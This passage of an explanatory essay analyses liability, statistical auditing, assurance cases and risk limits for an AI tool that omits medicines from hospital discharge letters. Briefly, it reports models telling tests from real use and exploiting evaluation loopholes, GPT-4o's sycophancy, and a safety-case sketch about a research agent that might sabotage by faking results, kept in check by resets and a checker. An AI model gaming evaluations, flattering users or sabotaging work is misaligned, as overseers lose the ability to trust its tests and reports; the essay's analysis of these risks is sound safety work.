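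All 100 hospitals use the same software, so a version that omitted five times as many medicines as comparable tools might be defective for every patient. But the claimant would need to know the normal omission rate, and nobody publishes one for discharge letters. A court might also tolerate more failures in a draft that a doctor is supposed to check than in a pacemaker.

Statistics are less helpful for showing who was harmed. Suppose that the tool's omissions harm ten patients a year, as in the earlier estimate, and that doctors harm another 20 by deleting the wrong line while they edit. If nobody kept the drafts, the two groups look the same. The chance that the tool harmed any one of these patients is

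10 / (10 + 20) = 33%

The directive doesn't define "likely". If a court took it to mean more than 50%, all 30 claims would fail, and the firm would pay nothing for the ten people its tool harmed. If the tool had harmed 25 people, the probability that it harmed any given patient would be 25/45, or 56%. All 45 claims might then succeed, including those of the 20 patients the tool didn't harm.

Stored drafts would identify the right patients, but the AI Act only requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and a claim may arrive years later. The directive penalises a company for withholding evidence only if that evidence is "at the defendant's disposal", which may not include drafts it deleted long ago. Longer retention is probably the first step towards making the new presumptions work for diffuse failures.

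### Remedies for groups and for risk

The directive lets an organisation sue on behalf of several injured people if European or national law allows it. A collective action would spread the cost of experts, and the organisation would need to prove the firm's error rate only once. It would still need to find patients who know, or could learn, that a letter harmed them.

Health insurers may be better placed to act. AOK Sachsen-Anhalt, a German public health insurer, was a party in the pacemaker case. The directive allows claims by anyone who has legally taken over an injured person's rights, which can include an insurer that paid for treatment. An insurer with members in many hospitals might notice a rise in bleeding after discharge that no single hospital could detect.

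A regulator can act without an identified victim. Reed and colleagues want regulators and companies to monitor AI systems in operation, with access to logs and possibly the authority to suspend a system. They cite two British financial rules that health regulators could adapt. One requires banks to secure certain terms from important suppliers, including disclosure of problems and access for the regulator. The other lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the financial system, which brings the supplier under direct supervision. A fault in ten discharge letters a year would not meet a threshold like that, so a health regulator would need a lower one. Reed and colleagues also warn that regulators may lack the expertise and that foreign governments may object to having their companies supervised.

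A compensation fund could charge for risk directly. The directive permits such schemes where victims can't recover from anyone liable, for instance because a company is insolvent, and some European countries already compensate people whom a medicine harmed without being defective. Suppose that each of the ten injuries costs €60,000. A levy that covered them would be

(10 × €60,000) / 2,000,000 drafts = €0.30 per draft

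If only one of the ten patients sued and won, ordinary liability would cost the firm €0.03 per draft, a tenth of the harm. Liability insurance has the same weakness if insurers base premiums on past claims. With a levy based on measured errors, a firm that halved its harmful omissions would pay half as much, even if no patient discovered what had happened.

| Remedy | Does someone have to find the victims? | Does someone have to prove a defect? |
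|---|---|---|
| Individual claim | Yes | Yes, in each case |
| Collective action | Yes | Yes, once for the group |
| Regulator's order | No | Depends on the regulator's powers |
| Fund with a levy | Only to pay them | No, but someone must measure the error rate |

A levy can also create bad incentives. If the firm reported its own error rate, it would have a financial reason to undercount errors, and if the fund paid every claim, hospitals might have less reason to check letters. The fund would therefore need its own auditors.

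### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named an old objection to shared responsibility "the problem of many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible, and some escape blame while others take it unfairly. The laboratory could point to the firm's instructions, the firm to the doctor's signature, and the hospital to the firm's safety case. Naming one responsible organisation would at least give the patient somewhere to seek redress.

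For compensation, the directive largely answers this objection. If the firm and the laboratory are both liable, either can owe the patient the whole sum, so the patient doesn't have to collect a small share from each. The two can dispute their shares later at their own expense. Making one party solely responsible would also work poorly if that party were the hospital, which can't repair the model, or the laboratory, which can't observe the wards.

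The objection is stronger before any harm occurs. If three organisations share responsibility for auditing signed letters, each may assume that another is doing it, and no court will intervene because no patient has complained. Ryan and colleagues' approach works better here because it assigns each task to a named actor and lets analysts mark any that are missing. The firm could be responsible for the audit, and the hospitals for supplying the records. Thompson also recommends separate oversight bodies, since a firm that audits its own product has a reason to find few problems.

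## What evidence can support a claim about rare or scattered failures?

Whoever audits the discharge letters has to decide how many to read and what the count will prove. The simplest result is a test with no failures at all. If a tool fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

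p ≈ 3/n

Finding no omissions in 3,000 drafts supports a claim of at most one omission in 1,000 drafts. A claim of at most one in a million needs 3 million drafts with no omissions. The 100 hospitals would take 18 months to produce that many, and someone would have to check them all.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A tool that omits a medicine from one draft in 10,000 is ten times better than the first claim requires, but it would still fail a test of 3,000 drafts about one time in four. Testers can allow a few failures if they check more drafts. In the software firm's trial, pharmacists found four errors in 10,000 drafts. The upper bound for that result is 0.092%, which just supports the firm's claim of at most one in a thousand. A fifth error would have raised the bound to 0.105%.

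These figures assume that the drafts are independent, but drafts from the same hospital aren't. Suppose omission rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, around an average of 0.1%. If all 10,000 drafts came from three hospitals, the estimate of the average rate would be only about as precise as one from 2,300 independent drafts. Taking 100 drafts from each of the 100 hospitals would avoid this loss without any extra reading.

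### A billion hours without a failure

For the most dangerous systems, no feasible number of tests is enough. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the standard argument in 1993. If a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is about

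n / (n + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this to airliners, whose critical systems are allowed to fail catastrophically at most about once in a billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

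Regulators certify airliners anyway because engineers have also examined the design and have good reasons to think it contains few faults or none. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with test results without claiming more than the engineers believe.

Suppose they are 95% confident that a program has no dangerous fault, but have no idea how often a fault would cause a failure if there were one. The program passes 1,000 tests, and they want to know the chance that the next 10,000 uses will also be clean. A fault that often caused failures would probably have shown up in the tests, and one that almost never did would probably stay hidden in the next 10,000 uses too. The method assumes whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction, which here is about 1 in 4,100. At that rate, a faulty program would pass the 1,000 tests with a probability of 0.784 and get through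 all 11,000 runs with a probability of 0.069. The chance of 10,000 clean uses is then at least

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.069) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784) = 96.4%

Without the engineers' prior confidence, the figure would be 1,000/11,000, or 9%. That confidence alone guaranteed 95%, so the tests added very little, and the method is only as reliable as the engineers' reasons for being confident.

The software firm could perhaps justify such confidence in the short conventional program that compares each draft with the list of stopped medicines. It couldn't do so for the model, because language models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects" (Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 position paper). Believing only that the failure rate lies within some range helps less. The general formula in Salako and Muhammad (2025), *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*,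 also covers this case. If the firm is 90% confident that the omission rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and 3,000 drafts are clean, the chance that the next 1,000 will be clean is at least 89%. With no prior information, it would be 75%.

Salako and Muhammad warn that even small departures from independence can change such results significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the other evidence is weak, more clean runs can eventually reduce an assessor's conservative confidence, because a long series of them might mean only that the tests resembled each other. For example, three thousand drafts for patients with two-day stays would reveal little about drafts for patients who stay for ten days.

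Bloomfield and Rushby describe another way to reduce testing, called bootstrapping. Before a new aircraft type enters service, engineers might need confidence in only its first 100,000 hours rather than its whole lifetime. For that, 10,000 hours of testing could be enough, and a first year without failures then supports the claim for the next. Early passengers bear more risk than later ones. The method also requires future operation to resemble past operation, so if a tool gets a new model every few months, part of its record would stop counting as evidence each time.

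### A rise from 0.10% to 0.12%

The discharge tool needs a different kind of test because its failures aren't rare in total. It leaves out a medication change about five times a day across the 100 hospitals, and an auditor wants to know whether the rate has risen. If the omission rate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, there would be 400 more omissions a year and, on the earlier figures, two more harmed patients.

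To detect the change, the auditor compares a group of drafts from before with a group from after. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the "power") of noticing a real change. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

drafts, where 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%.

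| Omission rate rises from 0.10% to | Drafts to check in each group | Time for one hospital to produce one group | Time for all 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 431,000 | Over 21 years | 11 weeks |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | Nearly 4 years | 2 weeks |
| 0.20% | 23,500 | 14 months | 4 days |
| 0.50% | 2,900 | 8 weeks | Half a day |

A single hospital can notice that its omission rate has risen fivefold, but it will never notice a rise of a fifth. The hospitals could detect the smaller rise by pooling their results, but pooling can also hide a local problem. If the rate rose to 0.50% in only three hospitals, the combined rate would be 0.112%, so the auditor should also look at each hospital separately.

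Pooling provides enough drafts, but there are not enough people to read them. At five minutes per draft, checking 431,000 would take about 36,000 hours, or more than 21 doctors working for a year, and the comparison needs twice that. If the auditor only wants to compare two versions of the model, much less reading is needed. The firm can run both versions on the same records and have someone read only the pairs of drafts whose medicine lists differ. If the lists differ in 2% of records, that leaves about 8,600 pairs. This method would reveal the effect of an update, but not a change in the wards' record-keeping.

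### When the checker makes mistakes

Having software check the drafts saves labour, but when omissions are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a checker catches 90% of omissions (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct drafts. At a true omission rate of 0.1%, 100,000 drafts contain 100 omissions. The checker catches 90 of them and raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 drafts, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

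An auditor who counted every alarm as an omission would estimate an omission rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Subtracting the expected false alarms would correct the estimate only if the false-alarm rate stayed constant. A rise in that rate from 1% to 1.02% would look much like a rise in omissions from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even if the checker were perfectly stable, detecting that rise in omissions from the alarms alone would take about 5.4 million drafts in each group, nearly three years of output from all 100 hospitals.

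A much better method is to have a pharmacist read every draft that the checker flags. The auditor would then need about 479,000 drafts in each group, slightly more than before because the checker misses some omissions. But the pharmacist would read only about 5,200 drafts in the first group, which would take around 430 hours instead of 36,000.

A serious weakness of this approach is that it can miss a rise in the omission rate if the checker's sensitivity falls at the same time. Suppose an update raised the omission rate to 0.12% but made the omissions subtler, so that the checker's sensitivity fell to 75%. The pharmacist would confirm omissions in 0.09% of drafts, the same as before the update, and the auditor would see no change. The firm should therefore retest the checker after every update, using drafts that people have read in full.

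People also need to agree on what counts as an error. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, model a program whose testers may have the wrong standard for a correct result. With their invented probabilities, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, but only 13% if the testers first make sure the specification is clear enough to test against. For the discharge tool, the auditor would have to decide in advance whether a medicine the hospital paused for two days and then restarted counts as a change.

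### From the laboratory's tests to the wards

The firm would save a lot of work by using the laboratory's own test results. But the hospitals may differ from the laboratory in their inputs, instructions, surrounding software and users, and cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that each of these differences can matter.

- Inputs: The meta-analysis of Epic's first sepsis model by Patel and colleagues in 2026 includes nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.
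- Instructions: When OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, the company's first remedy was to change the model's standing instructions, before it restored the old version.
- Surrounding software: In the 2026 study by Tuttle and colleagues, a simulated eight-hour mute after each alert reduced the second sepsis model's hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53.
- Users: The same GPT-4o update had generally done well on standard test sets, but once it was released, users soon noticed the flattery.

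None of these cases involved omissions from letters, and the sepsis models are not language models. They show that results can change between settings, but not how much the discharge tool's results would change.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The report is mainly concerned with the most capable models and severe risks. An invented patient record might be tidy enough for a model to distinguish it from a real one, though it isn't clear that the model would then copy a medicines list more carefully. The firm can largely avoid the problem by testing the finished tool on real records without showing doctors the drafts.

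If the laboratory publishes separate rates for different inputs, the firm can correct for some differences by calculation. Suppose the model omits a change in 0.05% of short records and 0.55% of long ones. With 10% long records, as in the laboratory's tests, the overall rate is 0.10%. In a hospital where 40% of records are long, it is

0.6 × 0.05% + 0.4 × 0.55% = 0.25%

This only works for differences that somebody has thought to measure. A hospital can look for other differences with a small test of its own. If its true omission rate is 0.5% or more, a random sample of 600 drafts has about a 95% chance of containing at least one omission. Reading them would take 50 hours. Finding one omission would be a good reason to read more drafts, but it wouldn't prove that the hospital has a problem, since a sample of that size would contain at least one 45% of the time even at a rate of 0.1%.

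### What each kind of evidence can support

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". "The model scored 97% on a summarising benchmark" is a measurement. "The tool seldom omits a medicine" is useful, and an author who wants to get from one to the other has to explain why the step is justified. The main kinds of evidence for AI systems differ in how far they can support that step:

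| Evidence | What someone measures | What it can support for the discharge tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Scores on a fixed set of tasks | One model copies lists more reliably than another on similar texts | The omission rate on ward records |
| Red-teaming | Failures that people provoke on purpose | A certain kind of failure is possible | How often it happens in ordinary use |
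| Field trial | Errors in a sample of real drafts | The omission rate for one version in the hospitals sampled | Other hospitals, later versions, very rare failures |
| Process evidence | Records of how people designed, reviewed and changed the tool | The team looked for known kinds of fault and controlled its changes | Whether it found them all |
| Interpretability | Activity inside the model as it works | An explanation of why it overlooks certain details | Whether other causes of omission exist |

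Red-teaming doesn't measure how often a tool fails, because testers choose the cases instead of sampling them. If they find 20 ways to make one tool omit a medicine and five ways for another, they haven't shown that the first tool is worse. If they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill and the time they had. Process evidence is weak support for an error rate, but it can help to justify the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs. In principle, interpretability could also help to justify confidence in the model itself, by explaining how it will treat records that nobody has tested, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for current AI.

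How much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the omission rate is 1 in 10,000, and the alternative is 1 in 1,000. A run of 3,000 drafts with no omissions has a probability of 74% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, so the ratio is about 15. Doctors sign 98% of drafts unchanged, but this is almost equally likely at either rate, because omissions are rare and doctors miss many of them. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and even 20,000 signatures a year provide almost no evidence about omissions.

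An argument from the design can be stronger than any test. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, the firm could have conventional software, rather than the model, copy the record system's list of stopped medicines into the letter. If that software is correct and nobody edits its output, the letter can't omit anything on the list. The firm would then need statistics only for medicines that doctors mention in free-text notes and for errors in the list.

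### Confidence in the whole argument

A safety case combines many such pieces of evidence, and a decision-maker wants to know how much to trust the conclusion. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and judging assurance cases, reviewers check the logic, look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and assess the residual risks. They estimate a probability only after these steps, and only if it is useful.

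The logical standard requires the lower claims in each step to together guarantee the higher one, so a gap in the reasoning has to appear as a missing claim. In the hospital example, "drafts seldom omit medicines" and "doctors catch most omissions" don't guarantee that medication errors pose an acceptable risk, because a letter can also give the wrong dose. The finished argument should be "indefeasible", meaning reviewers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. This doesn't require certainty, but it is very hard to meet for a tool whose error rate may differ in the next hospital. The firm might have to limit its claim to hospitals whose records it has tested the tool on.

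Outsiders are often better at finding defeaters than the people who wrote the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends using reviewers whose explicit aim is to find flaws. It cites an external review of a missile defence system in which the reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

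One way to score a safety case is to count the doubts that reviewers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that nine out of ten doubts are resolved. It would be misleading to treat this score as a probability, because a team that thought of only two doubts and resolved both would have a perfect score, and the one doubt left unresolved in a 9|10 might be the one that matters.

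### Why multiplying probabilities misleads

It is tempting to give each claim a probability and multiply them all. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The argument was that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack, revise its safety case and take the model offline, all within seven days. It had seven components that needed a probability. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needed about 99.3%, since

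0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such confidence for claims like these, and a complete safety case would contain many more. With multiplication, every uncertain claim added also lowers the result, so a case that states its assumptions can score worse than one that leaves them out.

Bloomfield and Rushby had suggested multiplication themselves, along with a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. In December 2025 they wrote that they no longer recommend either for general use, because the right calculation depends on how the claims are related. They illustrate this with three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

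| How the three claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| All must be true, and each makes the next more likely | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 86.5% |
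| Each supports the same conclusion by an independent method | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

Multiplying the three figures is right only in the second row. If a field trial, a design argument and an independent audit all support the same omission rate, multiplying would lower the firm's confidence with each added piece of evidence. But the 99.7% in the last row is just as misleading if all three pieces of evidence rely on records from the same teaching hospitals.

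The new method can also lower confidence when favourable evidence is added. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, tests give 95% confidence in a claim and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the methods are independent and adequate, which gives 89.5%, lower than the 95% from the tests alone. A reviewer who doubts the independence would do better to use the higher of the two original figures, 95%, which Bloomfield and Rushby's report gives as the cautious option for overlapping evidence.

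Averages have the opposite problem, because they can hide a weak claim. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 10%, the average is still about 91%. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA used examples like this to criticise earlier methods. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their reviewers check the logic first and would reject an argument with such a doubtful claim. This reply works well for a claim at 10%, but it is less convincing for a claim at 70%, which a busy reviewer might accept as true.

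The probabilities are also judgements. Barrett and colleagues propose asking a panel of language models for them, because others could repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models make the same errors.

None of this makes it wrong to multiply the firm's omission rate by the share of omissions that doctors miss. That calculation predicts how many faulty letters go out, and its result is part of the claim. Confidence is how strongly someone believes that the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two by asking how bad things would be if the argument were wrong. Suppose the firm is 90% confident in its prediction of 200 faulty letters a year across all the hospitals, and thinks there would be 1,000 if it were mistaken. The expected number is

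0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 280

If a mistake could instead cause 10,000 faulty letters, the expected number is 1,180, even though the firm is as confident as before. A hospital that hears only "90% confident" can't tell these two situations apart.

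## How much scattered error is acceptable, and who adds it up?

Even if 200 faulty letters a year can be reliably predicted, someone still has to decide whether that is too many. Safety engineers have three main ways to do this. They can set a fixed limit, compare the new system with existing practice, or require the organisation to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far too much.

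### Three ways to set a limit

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out fixed limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits if it is as low as reasonably practicable. These are guidelines for workplaces and industrial sites, not medical software, but they show how such limits treat diffuse harm.

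Suppose one in ten of the harms from the discharge tool is fatal. The tool would then cause one death a year among 2 million patients, an individual risk of 1 in 2 million, which is broadly acceptable. If 10,000 hospitals used the tool, 100 patients would die each year, but the individual risk would still be 1 in 2 million. A limit on individual risk therefore protects each patient without limiting the total number of deaths.

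Some patients can also face a much higher risk than the average. If 120,000 of the patients take blood thinners and all the deaths occur among them, their risk is 1 in 120,000, about eight times the broadly acceptable level. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when to deploy language models, therefore recommends that risk limits hold for each affected group as well as for everyone together.

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It treats a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Like California's definition of catastrophic risk, this limit leaves out harm spread over many letters. HSE's guidance for inspectors explains that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE may be right about public opinion, but this means that diffuse harm gets less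 weight than the same number of deaths in a single accident.

The second approach, comparison, is easier to explain to a patient. Suppose that before the tool arrived, doctors left a medication change out of 0.02% of letters, which harmed 20 patients a year. The tool halves that number. But a hospital that never audited its old letters has nothing to compare the tool with, and poor existing practice can make a mediocre tool look good. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a broader version from established industries called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation can accept a new risk if it has reduced other risks by at least as much. According to the paper, decisions about overall risk are underdeveloped for the most capable AI models, whose possible harms range from cyberattacks to a gradual loss of trust.

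The third approach comes from a 1949 English court case about a coal mine. An organisation may refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE adds that it makes no difference whether the organisation can afford the measure. For diffuse harm, the result depends on who does the calculation. Suppose a change to the discharge software would cost £200,000 a year and prevent half of the harms, each valued at £100,000:

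- One hospital: 0.05 harms prevented × £100,000 = £5,000 a year
- All 100 hospitals: 5 harms prevented × £100,000 = £500,000 a year

The cost is 40 times the benefit for one hospital, but the benefit is two and a half times the cost for the firm that serves all 100, so the firm would have to make the change. HSE tells organisations to assess risk across the whole system instead of location by location, which supports counting the benefit across all 100 hospitals. But it also limits the duty to risks that the organisation can control or mitigate, and the firm could reply that it doesn't control the wards.

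### Ten harms a year in nobody's safety case

The laboratory's and the firm's safety cases contain only omission rates. Each hospital's gives a figure of one harmed patient every ten years, which a hospital could reasonably accept. Someone would have to add up the hospitals' figures to find the total of ten a year, and none of these safety cases requires this.

Satellites present a similar problem. Under an American guideline from 2001, a satellite that falls back to Earth should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone. If 6,000 satellites a year fell at exactly that limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.6 a year, even though every operator had complied. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) projected the same figure for 2035 if 12 planned satellite networks were complete and debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites reached the ground. According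 to the FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites* (2023), the American communications regulator assesses each spacecraft separately, so it doesn't account for the cumulative risk. The FAA could write rules for the total, but they would not cover satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad.

The projection may be far too high, though the gap in the rules exists either way. In AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*, SpaceX responds that its satellites burn up completely and that the FAA's consultants relied on a 23-year-old study of satellites not designed to do so. The FAA had acknowledged that the increase in risk would be minimal if SpaceX was right.

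HSE's limit for large accidents suggests a way to close such a gap. It applies to a "single major industrial activity", and HSE counts a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods, as one activity even though it passes through many places. By the same reasoning, one version of the discharge software in 100 hospitals is one activity. Only the firm has a contract with every hospital, so the total belongs in its safety case, and the hospitals would have to report how many omissions their doctors miss. The firm shouldn't choose the limit, though. As *RADE* points out about operators, a looser limit makes more deployments look acceptable, so whoever profits from the deployment has an interest in setting a loose one.

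### Dividing a limit among 100 hospitals

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats the risk that a developer may take as a budget, which the developer divides among its model's capabilities. A health regulator could divide a total limit among hospitals in the same way. If hospital i produces nᵢ drafts, of which a share eᵢ omit a change, its doctors catch a share cᵢ of the omissions, and a share h of the rest harm a patient, the limit B requires

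Σ nᵢ eᵢ (1 − cᵢ) h ≤ B

If B is ten harms a year and the hospitals share it equally, each is allowed 0.1 harms a year. The example hospital uses its full allowance, since 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1.

A hospital can't check its share by counting harmed patients, because even one would be ten times its share for the year. It could instead show that at most 0.01% of its signed letters are faulty, but it would have to check 30,000 letters and find no omissions, and that is 18 months of its entire output. Each hospital's share also shrinks as more hospitals adopt the tool. If another 100 adopted it, every existing share would halve, although nothing had changed on those wards. And if the regulator checks only the total, one hospital's patients can bear far more than their share. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk, makes the general point that unused budget in one part can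 offset an excess in another.

That offsetting at least keeps the total down when hospitals have their bad years at different times, but it stops working when they share a model. Suppose each hospital has a 5% chance of a bad year, in which the expected harm is one patient instead of 0.1. In the first column below, bad years have local causes, such as a new record form. In the second, every bad year comes from a faulty model update that reaches all 100 hospitals.

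| | Local causes | One shared update |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad year at a given hospital | 5% | 5% |
| Average harms a year, all hospitals | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Usual pattern | About five hospitals have a bad year, and 14 or 15 patients come to harm | Ten patients a year for 19 years in 20, then about 100 in one year |
| Chance of more than 40 harms in a year | Almost none | 5% |

Each hospital could write the same safety case in both situations, because its own risk is the same. The regulator could still divide a limit on the average among the hospitals, since averages add up even when failures have a common cause. It couldn't divide a limit on the worst year this way, so it would have to set aside part of the total for shared faults and assign that part to whoever decides when an update goes out, either the firm or the laboratory.

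### The low-stakes argument

Limits of this kind tell a developer how much error is too much. A developer also needs an argument that a system known to make mistakes will stay within them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out the most detailed one. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. To train it, the company has two copies of the model debate whether an answer is correct. A simulated human judge picks the winner, and the company rewards the copies accordingly. The safety case then makes four claims:

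1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim holds only in a "low-stakes" setting. The term comes from *Low stakes alignment*, a 2021 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Here ρ is the most damage any one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the model makes before the developer can retrain it on the results. The stakes are low if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The developer then doesn't have to foresee every unusual situation, because the model can make a few mistakes in a new one and then be retrained on them.

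In the research company, Buhl and colleagues keep the stakes low by design. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, which a separately trained checker examines. The company then resets the data centre. To use invented figures, suppose sabotage takes at least Z = 10 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. It makes one error per run on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it.

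The calculation is sensitive to how errors cluster. If the agent made no errors in 99 runs and 100 errors in the next, its average rate would still be 0.1%, but one run in 100 would exceed the limit instead of one in nine million.

Buhl and colleagues also give a version of the argument for continuous losses. Over T decisions, the total loss compared with an ideal system is at most of the order of

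ρk√T + ρε′T

The first part, the loss from adapting to new situations, grows more slowly than use. The second, the loss from errors that training never removes, grows in direct proportion to use. For the discharge tool, this second part is the diffuse harm. Doubling the number of letters doubles the number of harmed patients, however often the laboratory retrains the model.

### When the developer doesn't run the system

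In the sketch, one company trains the model, operates it, sees everything it does and designs its surroundings. With the discharge tool, those powers belong to three organisations, which weakens each premise.

The error rate comes first. Buhl and colleagues would subject every answer to a debate. The laboratory can't hold these debates because it can't read the drafts, but the firm could. One model would argue that a draft omits a medicine, another would argue that it doesn't, and a pharmacist would judge. Debate suits omissions well, because a debater can point to the line in the record that the draft left out. Like any second checker, the debaters would need the full record.

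Pharmacists can't judge 2 million debates, so the firm would want an AI judge for most of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of judge on little-known facts about science and technology. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41% to 58%, on questions with two possible answers. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The human result is encouraging because the experiment deliberately included many people who started with a false belief, but 58% is far too low to certify an error rate of one in a thousand. The tasks also differ, since checking a medicines list is easier than judging an unfamiliar scientific claim.

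Next, somebody has to retrain the model. The laboratory can, but it doesn't receive the errors. The firm receives the doctors' edits, but if it tuned the tool on those, the visible mistakes would disappear and the omissions that doctors overlook would remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in AI-generated research, where training for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

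Retraining may also fail to keep the error rate near the judges' own. In ordinary online learning, where a learner is given an answer after each attempt, its error rate can approach the rate at which those answers are wrong. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the error rate can be much higher when learning from debates. For any constant d above 1, they constructed problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs k times, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. These are worst cases, and real models may do better, but a developer can't assume that if 0.1% of verdicts are wrong, only 0.1% of the model's answers will be wrong.

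The third premise concerns the setting, which the laboratory doesn't choose. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre after each run because errors could otherwise accumulate across runs. Hospitals can't reset a patient's record. A letter that fails to mention that the hospital stopped a blood thinner goes into the record, and the tool may read it and repeat the mistake when the patient returns. Errors can also lean the same way without any intent behind them. Random mistakes in doses might partly cancel out across a population, but leaving out stopped medicines always keeps patients on drugs they should no longer take. Christiano warned in *Low stakes alignment* that a situation can "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand, even if each decision is low-stakes.

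Whether the tool is low-stakes also depends on what counts as unacceptable in this setting. The tool is far from a limit of 50 harmed patients a year, but if the limit is one preventable death, then Z = 1 and the tool isn't low-stakes. The argument can't determine the limit, because the limit is one of its inputs. A hospital, which sees one harm in ten years, may well choose a different limit from a patient, whose own life is at risk.

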